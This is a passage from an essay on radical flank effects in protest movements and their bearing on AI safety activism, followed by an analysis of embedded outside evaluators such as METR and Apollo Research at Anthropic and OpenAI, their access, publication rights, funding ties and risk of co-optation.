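Radical groups can help moderate ones by frightening an institution into dealing with the moderates, as when Burroughs Wellcome's fear of protest got Peter Staley and Harrington a meeting. They can also make the moderates look more reasonable to the public. But they can do harm if people blame the whole movement for their actions. These are called radical flank effects. Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), an early study, found that outside donations to moderate civil rights groups rose as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s.

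The best experimental evidence is in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each, people read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group in the same movement whose tactics and demands varied. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical demands alone made no difference.

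In earlier experiments with Kovacheff (*The Activist's Dilemma*, 2020), Feinberg and Willer found that blocking roads or vandalising property reduced support for the movement itself, because observers thought the protesters immoral and identified with them less. Both findings can be true, since a protest may reduce sympathy for a cause and still make its moderates look better.

A British survey found a similar effect outside the laboratory. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, questioned 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and supported it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from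 about 50 to 53 per cent. The survey had no comparison group that had missed the protest, so something else that month may have caused part of the rise.

Violence seems to be different. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined mass nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that armed groups fighting for the same cause did not generally help them and tended to reduce participation. The attack on Sam Altman's house was one person's act, far smaller than an armed campaign, but the finding gives PauseAI no reason to expect a benefit from it.

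None of these studies was about AI. If the results carry over, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look more moderate, while Stop AI's more extreme demand for a permanent ban would have little effect. The blockades' effect has probably been small so far, because in Britain the effect depended on people noticing the protest, and protests against AI companies have mostly drawn fewer than 300 people.

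The experiments also measured public support, whereas AI insiders need decisions from companies. Protest could even help the companies. If demonstrators make a company's safety team look like the sensible middle, the public may be satisfied with the team and lose interest in the pause that protesters want. This mattered less in AIDS activism, where both sides could want better trials.

Press coverage may have helped AI insiders more directly. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying the company had recently become more open. Anthropic may already have been moving that way, and METR had published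 its own terms the day before the announcement.

### Embedded evaluators and the tests for co-optation

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, with some of an employee's access, and report on its safety. They are the closest counterpart in AI to the activists on the ACTG's committees. The same tests for co-optation apply to them: whether the company changes its decisions, and whether the evaluators drop demands without explanation or go quiet in public.

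METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. It discloses that companies have given it access and free tokens (units of model use), and that it uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so no company could bankrupt it by withdrawing free use. Losing access to unreleased models would hurt it much more.

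Critics also point to evaluators' funding and personal ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that many evaluators developed with funding from effective altruism and that their staff move between evaluators, funders and AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Some ties of this kind would generally require a financial auditor to step aside. The ties give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they do not show that any finding was wrong. METR's disclosure also compares well with Harrington's blank entry on the federal HIV panel.

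Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. That appears to break a condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter opposes other significant business between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could probably meet that standard and still fail the Forum's.

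Evaluators' right to publish varies widely. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms and the objections of former staff.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data or model architecture | No company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
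| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on one set of alignment tests | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo also cannot publish information from OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers would not know what was left out.

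METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared while Anthropic was preparing to go public, when bad news could have been expensive. This is good evidence that access had not silenced METR. McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions on the speed of AI progress matched his own, and promised a report and new safety measures. Whether METR changed any of Anthropic's decisions will depend on those measures. He also said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it does not show how the new terms work.

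OpenAI's staff may have more to fear than its evaluators. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, so such dismissals could weaken an assessment even if the company censored nothing.

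METR also accepted less than it had asked for. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, including internal incidents, but OpenAI agreed only to a study of one large training run. ACT UP had held out for better seats on the ACTG, but it had a thousand people willing to march on the NIH. METR's wider proposal remains public, so anyone can see what it gave up. That makes the agreement look more like a compromise than co-optation.

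The evaluators' greatest weakness is that the companies they evaluate can remove them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. OpenAI need not remove its evaluators, because it can let a pilot of six weeks or four months end and choose others. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the Forum's detailed standard cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. A guaranteed term with a fixed renewal procedure could do so, though a conflict-of-interest rule hardly could.

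Companies have been able to withdraw more easily before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot early in 2026 in which a company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and no one would announce the withdrawal.

The reported terms for METR's place at Anthropic do not specify how long it lasts, how much notice Anthropic must give to end it, whether METR could finish and publish a report after leaving, or who would settle a dispute over redactions. METR can object in public, but readers would have to judge the objection without seeing the evidence. Its president testified to the Senate about AI incidents in September 2026, yet the terms do not specify whether embedded staff could take confidential concerns to Congress. If METR finds a model dangerous, the terms do not require Anthropic to delay it or even to reply.
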